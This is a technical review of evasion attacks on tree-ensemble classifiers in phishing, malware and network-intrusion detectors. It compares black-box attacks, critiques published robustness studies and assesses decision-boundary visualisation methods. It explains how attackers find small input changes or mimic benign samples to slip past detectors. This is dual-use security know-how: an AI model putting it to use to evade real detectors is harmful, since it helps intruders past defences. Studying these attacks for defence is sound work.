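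A search that changes one feature at a time can stop too early even when the attacker has full knowledge of the model. On a standard boosted MNIST model, Zhang and colleagues found that such a search stopped at an average L2 distance of 0.229, while a slower search that could switch any tree to any other leaf reached 0.081. Many leaves can be reached only by changing several features together, which the first search can't do because each of its changes must succeed on its own.

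### Random search with scores

Square Attack needs scores but no gradient, because it tries random changes and keeps those that make the model less confident in the correct class. In the three-tree forest, with a budget of 1 from (7, 6), one random change might lower x1 to 6. The malicious share falls from three thirds to two thirds, so the attacker keeps the change. If a later change lowers x2 to 5, the forest classifies the point as benign. An attacker who saw only labels could not have known that the first change helped, because the label was still malicious.

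Large random steps can cross thresholds that ZOO's small steps miss. The search can still fail because several features may have to change before any score changes. A success shows only that some evasion exists within the budget.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* compares the three attacks on random forests and XGBoost models for phishing pages and network traffic. The paper's robustness index is a model's average accuracy as the L-infinity budget rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. If no attack affects a model, its index equals its ordinary accuracy.

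| Dataset and model | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15, forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
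| HIKARI-2021, forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Which model looks safer depends on the attack, so a study that used only one attack could have favored either model. On the phishing data, XGBoost does better than the forest under ZOO but much worse under Square Attack. On UNSW-NB15, the forest does better than XGBoost under HopSkipJump but worse under Square Attack.

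The columns are not strictly comparable, because HopSkipJump ran on 120 test inputs and the others on 300, and the attacks had different numbers of queries. The query counts don't explain ZOO's failure, since ZOO made 980 queries per input at each budget on the phishing data and Square Attack made 150. The gap between the two attacks on XGBoost persisted over five repetitions with different random seeds, and its average on each dataset was between 0.53 and 0.58.

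*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* found that more queries did not help ZOO against XGBoost on the phishing data. The index stayed at 0.970 when ZOO used all the features instead of 12 per cent of them, and at 0.920 in a separate test with ten times as many rounds. Neither test changed the length of ZOO's trial steps, which determines whether a step leaves the box. ZOO did better against forests, and the paper attributes this to their smoother boundaries. A forest's output is also constant inside each box, so "smoother" can only mean smaller jumps or smaller boxes. The phishing forest had trees up to 12 levels deep, compared with 6 for XGBoost, and deeper trees usually put more thresholds within reach of a short step.

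The two models for NF-ToN-IoT and the two for HIKARI-2021 are at least 99.8 per cent accurate without an attack, but Square Attack pushes all four below an index of 0.5. Their high accuracy means that very few test inputs can have an exact twin in the other class. There could still be conflicting pairs at a budget of 0.3 standard deviations, and only the matching ceiling at this budget would distinguish their effect from that of badly placed thresholds. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* also warns that such high accuracy could come from features that reveal the label.

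### The same budget in different encodings

Sirait and Triwinarko prepared ToN-IoT, a network traffic dataset, in two ways. One-hot encoding, which gives each value of a categorical feature its own 0-or-1 column, produced 863 columns. Ordinal encoding, which replaces each value with a number, produced 38, which they then scaled by their standard deviations. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered inputs, combines and mutates them, and favours those with the lowest score for the correct class. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

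| Model and encoding | ZOO, targeted (%) | ZOO, untargeted (%) | Genetic attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, one-hot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forest, ordinal and scaled | 0 | 5 | 99.9 |
| XGBoost, one-hot | 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| XGBoost, ordinal and scaled | 0 | 80 | 100 |

With only two classes, a malicious connection can be misclassified in only one way, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. The jump from 0 to 80 per cent must therefore come from how the ZOO attack was carried out. The 80 per cent result also shows that ZOO can succeed against boosted trees, at least with some data and settings.

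Sirait and Triwinarko conclude that the forest is safer with one-hot encoding, but their comparison changes the scale along with the encoding. In both cases, the genetic attack could change each feature by at most 0.1. For an unscaled byte count this is a tenth of a byte, but after scaling it is a tenth of a standard deviation, which could be thousands of bytes. The forest may have resisted the attack simply because the attacker could hardly change anything.

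The same budget was enough against XGBoost, possibly because the two programs place thresholds differently. The forest's thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring training values, so changing a 0-or-1 feature by 0.1 cannot move it past 0.5. XGBoost's histogram method uses observed values as thresholds, so a split may test whether a feature is below 1, and lowering a 1 to 0.99 crosses that threshold. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, much of the measured difference comes from thresholds right next to the data and has little to do with class overlap.

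The manuscript has inconsistencies that call for caution. For example, XGBoost's accuracy under untargeted ZOO is 20 per cent in one table and 5 per cent in another.

### Collapse and near-certain success

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reached the opposite conclusion from the studies that used ZOO. They trained a forest and two neural networks on 1.2 million network connections, most of them attacks of various types. The forest was the most accurate, at 99.98 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 26.8 per cent when they allowed changes of 0.01 standard deviations per feature. One of the neural networks, which they call a CNN, was still 95.5 per cent accurate.

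The transfer attack used gradients to alter inputs against the CNN, then sent them to the forest. It did not search the forest itself for evasions. Its success shows that most of these inputs had an evasion within 0.01, under plain distance. A stronger attack could only have lowered the forest's accuracy further.

Raj and colleagues blame the abrupt boundaries that thresholds create. But every classifier's label changes abruptly at a boundary, including a neural network's, and the ease of evasion depends on how far the input is from that boundary. Another possible explanation is that the features include each connection's identifier and timestamp. If the attacks took place in separate sessions, a forest could classify them by their timestamps, and a slight shift in the timestamp would change the answer. Raj and colleagues did not test a forest without these features.

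The forest's accuracy barely changed when the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.1. At a budget of 0.05, accuracy was 26.6 per cent and F1, a measure that combines missed detections and false alarms, was 0.112. A model that labelled every connection benign would score almost the same, 26.9 per cent and 0.114. These scores alone do not establish that the forest did this, so its errors could be missed attacks, which help an intruder, or false alarms, which do not.

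The study also reports a "CLEVER" score for each class as a measure of how close its samples are to a boundary. The formula it gives is the average distance between samples of the same class, which measures how spread out the class is, not its distance from other classes. The score therefore cannot show whether the vulnerable classes overlap with others.

Success rates can be just as hard to interpret when a study leaves out the size of the changes. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a label-only attack for tables that mix numbers and categories. The attack ranks features by their influence on the prediction, expands the changes until the label flips, uses binary search to move back to the boundary and then restores features one by one. It succeeded on 95.9 to 100 per cent of inputs against random forests on five datasets, and about as often against the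 boosting programs XGBoost and CatBoost.

Attacks succeeded about as often against logistic regression and neural networks as against trees, so the success rates are not evidence that trees are especially weak. The results tables don't include perturbation sizes. If the size of the change is unlimited, an attacker who has one sample of another class can always succeed by copying it.

In two of the datasets, TicTacToe and Balance-Scale, changing an input can change its true class, so the classifier may have labelled some of the "evasions" correctly. The class of a TicTacToe board position depends on who has won, and the class of a Balance-Scale input depends on the weights and their distances from the centre.

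Kazoom and colleagues also cite an earlier black-box attack by Agarwal and Ratha on credit card approval data, which succeeded against a decision tree 32 per cent of the time. Their own attack succeeded against a decision tree on the same data 96 per cent of the time. The trees were not the same, but a gap this large is probably due more to the attacks than to the trees.

Koball, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Evasion Attacks on Tree-Based Machine Learning Models*, compared the sizes of the input changes needed to evade different models. Their three attacks worked against decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and isolation forests on network traffic. An isolation forest learns without class labels and flags inputs that random splits quickly separate from the rest. Evading it took significantly larger changes than evading the other models. It has no boundary between labelled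 classes, so overlap between classes cannot bring its boundary closer to an input in the same way. However, the measured changes are only upper bounds on the smallest changes that would work, and the attacks may have suited isolation forests less well.

### Retraining on Square Attack examples

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* also tests retraining the models on attack examples as a defence. The researchers generated Square Attack examples at a budget of 0.3, labelled them correctly, and added them to the training data, increasing its size by a quarter.

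For XGBoost on the phishing data, the index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001. Class overlap cannot explain most of the original weakness if a model trained on the same task can avoid it with almost no loss of accuracy. The result would also fit the threshold explanation, since training on slightly altered values with unchanged labels pushes thresholds away from the observed values.

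The phishing forest, by contrast, got slightly worse, from 0.769 to 0.720. The paper suggests that a budget of 0.3 was too large for a model that was already fairly robust. On UNSW-NB15, the forest improved from 0.184 to 0.340 and XGBoost gained 0.075, but the forest's accuracy at the full budget was still only 0.07.

A model trained on adversarial examples can resist the attack that produced them but remain vulnerable to others. The adversarial boosting of Kantchelian and colleagues, for example, made evasion three times as hard under L0 but easier under the other distances. The results for the XGBoost model on UNSW-NB15 are somewhat reassuring, because its index also rose by 0.081 under HopSkipJump and 0.045 under ZOO. The phishing model's index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, though the earlier figure came from an attack that barely worked. Computing the exact smallest change that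 evades each model, before and after retraining, would show how much of the gain is real.

### Inputs that could exist

Black-box attacks on tabular data often change every feature freely, and many of the resulting inputs could not occur. Suppose x2 in the three-tree forest is a category code that can only be 1, 6 or 9. The attacker then can't evade the forest by moving (7, 6) to (6, 5), because 5 is not a valid code. The nearest valid evasion is (4, 6), which raises the L-infinity distance from 1 to 3 and the L1 distance from 2 to 3.

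Linked features have a similar effect. If x1 and x2 must add up to 13, lowering one raises the other, and the closest evasion is (4, 9), at an L-infinity distance of 3 and an L1 distance of 6. In network records, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so an attack that changes these counts independently can produce records of traffic that no network could carry.

The phishing results are affected too. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* describes the 48 features as having two or three possible values. A 0-or-1 feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its two values are at least 2 standard deviations apart. Three evenly spaced values are at least 1 standard deviation apart. A budget of 0.3 therefore cannot turn one valid value into another. Where the description holds, a successful attack must have used values that no real page has, and the detector could block it by rounding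 each feature to its nearest valid value.

Kazoom and colleagues avoid some of this by changing categorical features only to allowed values and keeping numeric features within their permitted ranges. However, their distance measure gives more weight to changes in influential features, so the smallest change by that measure may not be the easiest one for an actual attacker to make.

The distance reported by a black-box attack without validity checks could be above or below what a real attacker needs to evade the classifier, because an incomplete search overstates that distance and accepting invalid inputs understates it.

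## Drawing decision regions in two dimensions

The three-tree forest has only two features, so a drawing of its input space shows every decision region in full, and a reader can measure every evasion on it. Any flat picture of a detector with 40 features leaves out most of the input space, which can mislead in two ways. The picture can show a false overlap, where samples of different classes look mixed although a simple tree separates them, or a false separation, where an input looks far from the other class although a small change would let it evade the model.

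### Two features at a time

The simplest way to draw decision regions is to vary two features, hold the others fixed and colour each pixel by the class the model predicts for that input. Distances in the picture correspond to real distances between inputs in feature space. However, the picture does not show any evasion that changes a fixed feature.

Suppose a majority-vote forest has three trees. Tree A votes malicious if x1 is above 4, tree B if x2 is above 5, and tree C if x3 is above 6. All three vote malicious at (7, 6, 6.2). If a plot of x1 and x2 holds x3 at 6.2, tree C votes malicious everywhere in it, so the only benign area is the corner where x1 is at most 4 and x2 is at most 5. In this plot, the input appears to need an L-infinity change of 3 to evade the forest. In the full space, lowering x2 by 1 and x3 by 0.2 is enough, so the minimum L-infinity change is 1.

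The plot can also make evasion look too easy if it holds x3 at a value other than the input's. At x3 = 5, tree C votes benign everywhere, so lowering x2 by 1 seems to be enough. The L1 distance in the plot is 1, but the true L1 distance is 1.2 because the input's x3 is 6.2 and has to be lowered too. The input's x1 and x2 give it a position in the plot, but the input itself lies outside the plotted slice.

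With forty features, drawing every pair takes 780 plots, and none of them shows an evasion that needs changes to three features.

### Flat slices through chosen inputs

A slice can change all the features at once. Three inputs x, a and b that do not lie on one line define a flat plane, and each pixel stands for the input

$$x + s(a - x) + t(b - x),$$

where s and t are the pixel's coordinates. A split on feature j with threshold τ appears where

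$$x_j + s(a_j - x_j) + t(b_j - x_j) = \tau,$$

which is a straight line. A slice of a tree ensemble is therefore a patchwork of polygons, usually with slanted edges, although every leaf box in the full space is axis-aligned. The slant comes from the angle of the slice. If x, a and b have the same value for some feature, no threshold on that feature appears in the picture.

In a slanted slice, lengths on the screen are proportional to Euclidean distances if the axes are at right angles and have the same scale, but they are not proportional to L-infinity distances. For example, changing one feature by 1 and changing two features by 1 each are steps of the same L-infinity distance, but the second is 1.41 times as long on the screen.

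### False overlap in scatter plots

Many papers show a projection of the data instead of a slice of the model. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and plots each sample's position along the top two. t-SNE and UMAP arrange the points so that close neighbours in the full space stay close in the picture. In their usual form, none of these methods uses the class labels or the trained model.

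Suppose two features are spread evenly from 0 to 100 regardless of class, and a third is 0 for every benign sample and 1 for every malicious one. The first two each have a variance of about 833, while the third has a variance of 0.25 if the classes are equally common. Reducing the data to two dimensions with PCA keeps the first two features, which account for more than 99.9 per cent of the total variance, so the classes look completely mixed in the plot. But a tree with one split at 0.5 on the third feature classifies every sample correctly.

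The result depends on the units. If we multiply the third feature by 1,000, its variance becomes 250,000, the first PCA axis follows that feature, and the classes form two separate bands. The tree's threshold moves from 0.5 to 500, but its predictions stay the same. The evasion cost also rises from 0.5 to 500, although the attacker's task has not changed.

Scaling every feature to the range 0 to 1 also reveals the separation, because the third feature then has a variance of 0.25 and the others about 0.08. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes all three variances equal, so the directions PCA keeps depend on chance differences in the sample.

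t-SNE and UMAP can fail in a similar way. With 1,000 samples in the original units, a sample's nearest neighbour is on average about 1.6 away on the first two features alone. This is more than the gap of 1 between the classes, so the neighbours that these methods try to keep together come from both.

The mixed picture wrongly shows the classes overlapping, but evasion does take only a small change in the original units, since 0.5 is tiny next to features that range up to 100. How hard that change is for an attacker to make depends on what the third feature records. If it records whether a trusted company has signed a file, the attacker may be unable to change it at all. To find out whether the classes overlap, we have to look for conflicting pairs in the full space.

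### How a decision boundary map works

A scatter plot leaves the space between samples blank. A decision boundary map fills it with the model's predictions. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*, set out the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. Train the classifier.
2. Project a set of samples to two dimensions.
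3. Build an inverse projection, which takes a position in the picture and returns a full input.
4. Lay a grid of pixels over the picture and rebuild an input for each one.
5. Run the classifier on the rebuilt inputs and colour each pixel by the predicted class.

Some maps also shade each pixel by the model's confidence, which for a forest is usually the share of trees that vote for the predicted class. This share is a poor guide to how much an attacker must change an input to evade the classifier, as with the contested input (10, 1) in the first section.

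The inverse projection is the difficult step, because many inputs can share one position in the picture. *UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network called NNInv, trained to return each sample's original features from its two coordinates. It can then produce an input for any pixel, including those where no sample landed.

The example with three features shows how much information this step can lose. PCA's inverse sets whatever the projection dropped to its average, so the third feature is 0.5 at every pixel. The tree classifies values of at most 0.5 as benign, so the whole map is benign and shows no boundary, even though the scatter plot of the same projection shows the classes completely mixed. One more malicious sample would raise the average above 0.5 and turn the whole map malicious.

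A learned inverse also makes errors that are large compared with the perturbations typically needed for evasion. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the best networks that Espadoto and colleagues tried had an average error per pixel of about 0.062 on MNIST and 0.073 on Fashion-MNIST. For ordinary boosted trees, Zhang and colleagues found that the exact minimum L-infinity perturbation needed for evasion averaged 0.014 and 0.013 on the same datasets.

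An image's largest pixel error is at least as large as its average error, so the rebuilt image is on average more than four times as far from the original as the nearest evasion is. Most errors of this size don't change the prediction, because they don't point in the direction an attacker would choose. Still, a map this inexact can't show how close the original image is to another class.

Reconstruction errors may matter more for tabular data. A network that rebuilds a 0-or-1 feature can return 0.4, a value no real email or connection has. The forest will still assign this input to a class, and the map will show it in the same colour as a valid input of that class.

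### Changing what the map preserves

The original method, often called DBM, combines UMAP or t-SNE with NNInv. A supervised version, SDBM, uses one neural network to learn both the projection and its inverse. SDBM produces smoother maps, but the user cannot choose the projection.

Espadoto and colleagues also used NNInv to draw the decision regions of an "ensemble" classifier. It took a majority vote among different kinds of model, including logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest, so it was not a tree ensemble in the usual sense. They say they used nine models but list ten. Each pixel is blue or red according to the majority, and fades to white as the vote approaches an even split.

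On images of 1s and 7s, UMAP put a wide gap between the two digits, while t-SNE left only a narrow one. The images and models were the same in both pictures, so the difference came from the projection. The models disagreed within UMAP's gap, while the boundary under t-SNE was sharp. UMAP's wide gap therefore does not show that the digits are easy to tell apart.

Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, change the distance that UMAP tries to preserve, so that it depends on the classifier. They divide the straight line between two inputs into n equal steps and add up the changes:

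$$d(x,y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1-\lambda)\, d_{JS}\big(f(p_{i-1}), f(p_i)\big) + \lambda\, d_S(p_{i-1}, p_i).$$

The points p₀ to pₙ lie on the line, and f gives the class probabilities at each. The first term measures how much these probabilities change from one point to the next, the second is the ordinary distance, and λ sets the balance between them. Adding up the changes along the line puts two inputs of the same class further apart if a region of another class lies between them. The formula uses no gradients, so it also works for tree ensembles, whose output changes in jumps.

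With this distance, the classes appear further apart in the picture than they are in the input space. If two inputs are 0.01 apart in the input space, on opposite sides of a threshold, a tree can assign them to different classes with full confidence. With λ = 0.5, the distance between them is then about 0.42, which is more than the 0.40 between two inputs that are 0.8 apart in the same box. A very small change to an input may therefore be enough for evasion even when a DeepView picture shows a wide gap between the classes.

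The steps can also be too long. In the modified forest from the first section, a benign strip lies between x1 = 3.9 and x1 = 4 when x2 = 6. Ten equal steps from (1, 6) to (9, 6) miss the strip because they include consecutive points at x1 = 3.4 and x1 = 4.2. Two of the three trees vote malicious at every sampled point, so the first term is zero and the two inputs count as if no other region lay between them.

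*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) projects estimates of each sample's Shapley values instead of its features. Shapley values measure how much each feature contributed to the model's output. The inverse projection is then trained to return the original features. Samples that look different but that the model treats alike should end up close together. Like DeepView's distance, this groups inputs by the model's behaviour, so positions in the picture are a poor guide to how far an attacker has to move an input.

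### Measuring the quality of a map

A map can be checked against the model at points where the model's prediction is already known. Watkin and colleagues define map accuracy as the share of samples that fall on a pixel labelled with the class the model predicts for them. They compared maps of the data with maps of Shapley values for a neural network on three image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-4 (a four-class subset of CIFAR-10).

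| Dataset | Model accuracy (%) | Map accuracy, data (%) | Map accuracy, Shapley values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| SVHN | 95.3 | 25.3 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 |

The ordinary SVHN map disagreed with the network on three quarters of the samples, so the map's many small islands are not evidence that the network's decision regions were badly fragmented. Shapley values greatly improved map accuracy on SVHN but reduced it on the other two datasets. Watkin and colleagues give the accuracy of the ordinary MNIST map as 96.8 per cent in their table and 95.8 per cent in their text. They tested no tree ensembles.

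In the Shapley map of SVHN, the digits 3 and 7 each had several separate zones, which corresponded to light digits on a dark background and dark digits on a light one. The map also showed that a band of 3s beside the 1s, which looked solid in the scatter plot, was much narrower than it appeared. In a scatter plot, points drawn later cover earlier ones, so the drawing order can hide a class.

To check the projection, Schulz and colleagues classify each point by its five nearest neighbours in the picture and count how often the result differs from the model's label. To check the inverse, they compare the model's prediction on a rebuilt sample with its prediction on the original. They recommend doing this both for samples used to fit the inverse and for samples left out, because the left-out samples test the empty parts of the map.

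A map can pass all these checks and still be misleading about how far an input must move to evade the classifier, because the checks compare classes and ignore distances. Wang, Machado and Telea include a more relevant check, which tests whether pixels near a boundary in the map represent inputs near a boundary in the full space. For a tree ensemble, the exact search could compute the distance in the full space, at least for a few hundred pixels.

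Espadoto and colleagues also draw a gradient map of how far the rebuilt input moves from one pixel to the next, with bright areas marking large changes. When they flattened the surface of a sphere with t-SNE, two lines in the picture had similar lengths, but the one that crossed a bright area joined points that were much further apart on the sphere. A strip of another class can therefore look narrower or wider in the picture than it is in the input space.

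### False separation on a boundary map

Each pixel stands for one input, and neighbouring pixels usually stand for similar inputs, so a boundary map covers a two-dimensional surface in the input space. For an input x on this surface M, the nearest boundary that the map can show is never closer than the true one:

$$\min_{x' \in M,\; c(x') \neq c(x)} d(x, x') \;\ge\; \min_{c(x') \neq c(x)} d(x, x').$$

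The left side covers only points on the surface, while an attacker can also move off it. In the forest with three features, the surface is the plane x3 = 6.2, and the plot overstates the L-infinity distance to the other class by a factor of three. If the surface does not pass through the other class's region, the map shows no boundary, even if one is nearby.

Wang and Telea, in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, tested how much of the input space three kinds of map cover. They first used three measurements from two species in the iris dataset, so they could draw the full space. They trained six classifiers, including a decision tree and a random forest. They then computed the true decision regions on a grid of 150 points per side and placed each map's surface in the same space.

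The boundaries in the maps were the curves where the surface cut through the true boundaries. For the decision tree, the region of one species had two separate parts. DBM's map showed both, but SDBM's and DeepView's did not. A reader of either of those maps would have underestimated how easily an input near the missing part could change class.

For data with more features, Wang and Telea estimated how many directions the rebuilt inputs vary in. For each point, they counted the PCA directions needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance among its 120 nearest neighbours. The original MNIST images needed 53 directions on average, but the rebuilt ones needed about two to six, depending on the method. When they rebuilt an input for every pixel, DBM and SDBM needed exactly two almost everywhere. DeepView averaged about 2.2 but needed more near the samples, up to nine on a dataset of human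 movements recorded by smartphones. When Wang and Telea sampled two of these areas more finely, the number fell to nearly two.

Wang and Telea found no sign that existing methods produce a surface that comes near every part of the space, although a surface that bends sharply could in principle do so, as a space-filling curve does. They also point out that none of the methods is designed to place the surface near the decision boundaries, where it would be most useful for studying evasion.

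Bending the surface more creates another problem. Wang and Telea extended the comparison to six inverse projections in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. One, iLAMP, covered much more of the space, but its surface broke up into disconnected triangles. On such rough surfaces, even logistic regression appeared to have a complicated decision boundary, although its true boundary is flat.

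The true boundaries of a tree ensemble have steps, so a jagged edge on the map could come from the trees or from the surface. With a method such as DBM, whose surface does not depend on the classifier, we can check by drawing a logistic regression's boundary on the same map. If that boundary is equally jagged, the trees are probably not the cause.

In *LCIP*, Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026) let the user move the surface. They train one network to record, in 16 numbers, what the projection loses about each sample, and another to rebuild the sample from these numbers and its position on the map. For pixels without a sample, they interpolate the 16 numbers from nearby samples. The user picks a place on the map and a target sample, then uses a slider to pull the surface towards the target. A second setting controls how much of the surrounding surface moves with it.

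Wang and colleagues demonstrate this on images, for example by making a frowning dog smile. An analyst studying a detector could pull the surface around a malicious sample towards various benign ones and see whether the class changes. This would explore more of the space than a fixed map, but each slider position still gives a single surface, and the rebuilt inputs are still approximate.

### Drawing the slice that contains the evasion

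If the exact search has found the closest evasion x′ of an input x, we can choose a slice that contains both. The line from x to x′ gives one axis, and we are free to choose the other. The picture then shows both inputs with no reconstruction error. The caption should give the distance from x to x′ under the metric that the search used, since the distance measured on the plot may differ.

For the input (7, 6, 6.2) in the forest with three features, (7, 5, 6) is a cheapest evasion. With x1 as the second axis, the slice consists of the points

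$$(7 + t,\; 6 - s,\; 6.2 - 0.2s).$$

Trees B and C both switch to benign at s = 1, so the forest classifies every point beyond that line as benign, whatever the value of t. The boundary is a Euclidean distance of 1.02 from the input, whereas in the plot that holds x3 at 6.2, the nearest benign point is 3.16 away. Both plots correctly show the same forest's predictions for the same input.

A good choice for the second axis is the direction of the nearest training sample of the other class, which can help show whether class overlap explains the short distance to the evasion. If the sample lies just beyond the evasion, the training data support the change in prediction there. If the evasion is close and the sample is far away, the attacker has probably reached a region that contains no training data. The MNIST results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that slices for 2s and 6s would usually show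 the second pattern.

Under L-infinity distance, many evasions may be equally close to the original input, because other features can change by smaller amounts without increasing the distance. In the example, (6, 5, 5.5) is at the same distance as (7, 5, 6) but would give a different slice. Picking the evasion with the smallest L1 distance among them keeps irrelevant changes out of the plot.

The pixels also have to be small enough to show narrow regions. If a picture of the modified forest covers x1 from 0 to 10 with 500 pixels, the benign strip is five pixels wide. With only 50 pixels, each pixel is 0.2 wide, twice the width of the strip, so the strip may disappear. If the search was approximate, x′ may not be the closest evasion, so the caption should describe the distance as an upper bound.

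### TA3: watching an attack on a decision tree

*TA3* (Jin and Chen, 2024) is an interactive system for testing decision trees under attack. The user chooses images, sets the limits of the attack and watches how the altered images move through the tree. The current version uses the One Pixel attack, which searches for a single pixel whose position and colour make a wrong answer most likely.

The display avoids some of the problems of projection. One plot gives each feature its own vertical axis and draws each image as a line across all of them. A diagram of the tree shows how many images follow each branch and where altered images take the wrong one. For a single tree, the diagram identifies the threshold that the attack crossed. A forest of 100 trees would need 100 such diagrams, and none of them alone would show whether the forest's prediction changes.

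The trees in the tests used 15 features computed from the pixels by PCA. Each feature is a weighted sum of the pixels, so changing one pixel can shift all 15 features. An attack with an L0 distance of 1 on the image may therefore have an L0 distance of 15 on the tree's inputs. A robustness radius computed from the leaf boxes would be a distance between feature vectors, not between images.

Jin and Chen also define several measures of an attack's effect. The attack-breach rate is the share of samples whose prediction changes. This includes misclassified samples that the attack corrects, so the adversarial-impact rate counts only changes from right to wrong. Both have versions restricted to one class, which would let a security analyst count missed attacks separately from false alarms.

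The case studies evaluating the system used CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One compared trees of depth 2, 4, 6 and 8. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the more accurate trees were also easier to attack. This is consistent with deeper trees having smaller boxes, but a tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, so it can predict at most four of the ten classes, and its predictions may be stable simply for that reason.

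Another case study varied how many features the training program could consider at each split. On Fashion-MNIST, raising the limit from 2 to 40 increased accuracy from 53.9 to 69.3 per cent and also increased the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack. This fits the earlier suggestion that random forests may miss safer splits because they consider only some of the features at each split. The evidence is weak because these were single trees, and a limit of 40 makes little sense for trees with 15 features.

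In the remaining case studies, the minimum number of samples needed for a split affected robustness, and some classes were easier to attack than others. None of the measures shows how large a change was necessary. Jin and Chen also did not test the system with other users, so it is unclear whether the display helps people find weaknesses they would otherwise miss.

### Reading evasion cost from a picture

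A map or slice can give an upper bound on the minimum distance needed to evade the model. For a given input, we take every pixel with a different class and compute the full-space distance from the input to the point the pixel represents. The shortest of these distances leads to a real evasion, even if the original input does not lie on the map's surface. A map of 500 by 500 pixels provides up to 250,000 candidates, so it works as a crude black-box attack. As with other such attacks, some candidates may be inputs that could not occur.

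The upper bound may be very loose, and a picture of this kind can't give a lower bound. A sample deep inside a large area of one colour can still have an evasion just off the plotted surface. Ruling that out requires an exact search or a proof that covers every input within a given distance of the sample.

Scatter plots give no bound, because they contain no predictions for the space between samples. Mixed colours are a reason to look for conflicting pairs in the full space, but the check is still needed when the plot shows a wide gap. On a boundary map, an island of another class beside a sample is a good place to start an exact search. The search may show that the island is an artefact of the inverse projection, or that the nearest evasion is even closer than it looks on the map.

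## Where evading inputs land in security detectors

An evading input may land among real samples of another class, or in a region with no samples where the model happens to predict that class. Class overlap can explain only the first outcome. A defender may be able to flag inputs that land in empty regions, but can hardly flag ones that match ordinary benign files.

### Empty space that a model calls benign

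A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. Biggio and colleagues point out that training minimises errors on samples, so it barely constrains the labels in regions where almost no samples fall. An attacker can use these regions even when the classes are well separated.

Suppose the three-tree forest was trained on benign samples with x1 from 1 to 3 and x2 from 1 to 4, and malicious samples with x1 from 7 to 9 and x2 from 6 to 9. Each tree separates the two groups perfectly. The groups are 4 apart in L-infinity distance, which is also the distance from the malicious sample at (7, 6) to the nearest benign sample, at (3, 4). That malicious sample can still evade the forest by moving to (6, 5), a change of 1.

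The amount of empty space that helps an attacker depends on which class the boundary encloses. If a model encloses the malicious samples and calls everything else benign, an attacker only has to look unlike known malware, but if it encloses the benign samples, the attacker has to imitate them. Biggio and colleagues therefore suggest penalising "blind spots", empty regions that the model labels benign, though they expect this to cause more false alarms. Buijs did something similar for trees by putting boxes around the benign samples, which made evasion harder but also increased false alarms.

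Empty space is a gamble for an attacker who has only a surrogate, a copy of the model trained on other data. Two models can agree wherever there are samples and still label the gaps differently. Biggio and colleagues address this with a mimicry term, which pulls the search towards real benign samples:

$$\min_{x'} \; \hat g(x') - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x', x_i)}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}.$$

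Here ĝ is the surrogate's malicious score, the x_i are n benign samples, and h controls how quickly a sample's influence decreases with distance. The weight λ balances a low score against resemblance to benign samples.

The mimicry term could be useful against tree ensembles, whose output is constant inside a box and so gives a search no direction there. For example, suppose the score is the forest's share of malicious votes, and the mimicry term uses one benign sample at (3, 4), L1 distance, h = 2 and λ = 1. Lowering x1 from 7 to 6.9 changes no votes, but it raises the mimicry term from 0.050 to 0.052, so the search can move toward the benign sample. Biggio and colleagues propose this use for models without gradients, but they tested only support vector machines (SVMs) and neural networks.

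In one test, an image of a 3 was altered until a linear SVM classified it as a 7. Without the mimicry term, the altered image hardly resembled a 7, yet the model reliably misclassified it. With the term, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

They also attacked PDF malware detectors that count keywords, allowing the attacker only to add keywords. Adding five to ten keywords evaded a linear SVM almost every time, and mimicry made these evasions less efficient. Against neural networks and SVMs with curved boundaries, mimicry made success more likely. However, the networks' output was nearly flat far from the boundary, so a search without the mimicry term often could not get started. The benefit of mimicry therefore does not prove that these models had no empty space labelled benign.

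### Trees that disagree

Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, propose flagging inputs on which the trees of a forest disagree. They reason that trees trained on different samples and features agree near the training data but extrapolate differently away from it. An evading input in empty space should therefore split the vote. If v is the share of trees voting malicious, their agreement score is

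$$A = 2\,|v - 0.5|.$$

Agreement among the trees is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0 when it is evenly split. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector labels an input "uncertain" if between 25 and 75 per cent of the votes are malicious. At (6, 5), one of the three trees in the example votes malicious, so the agreement is 0.33 and the detector labels the input "uncertain".

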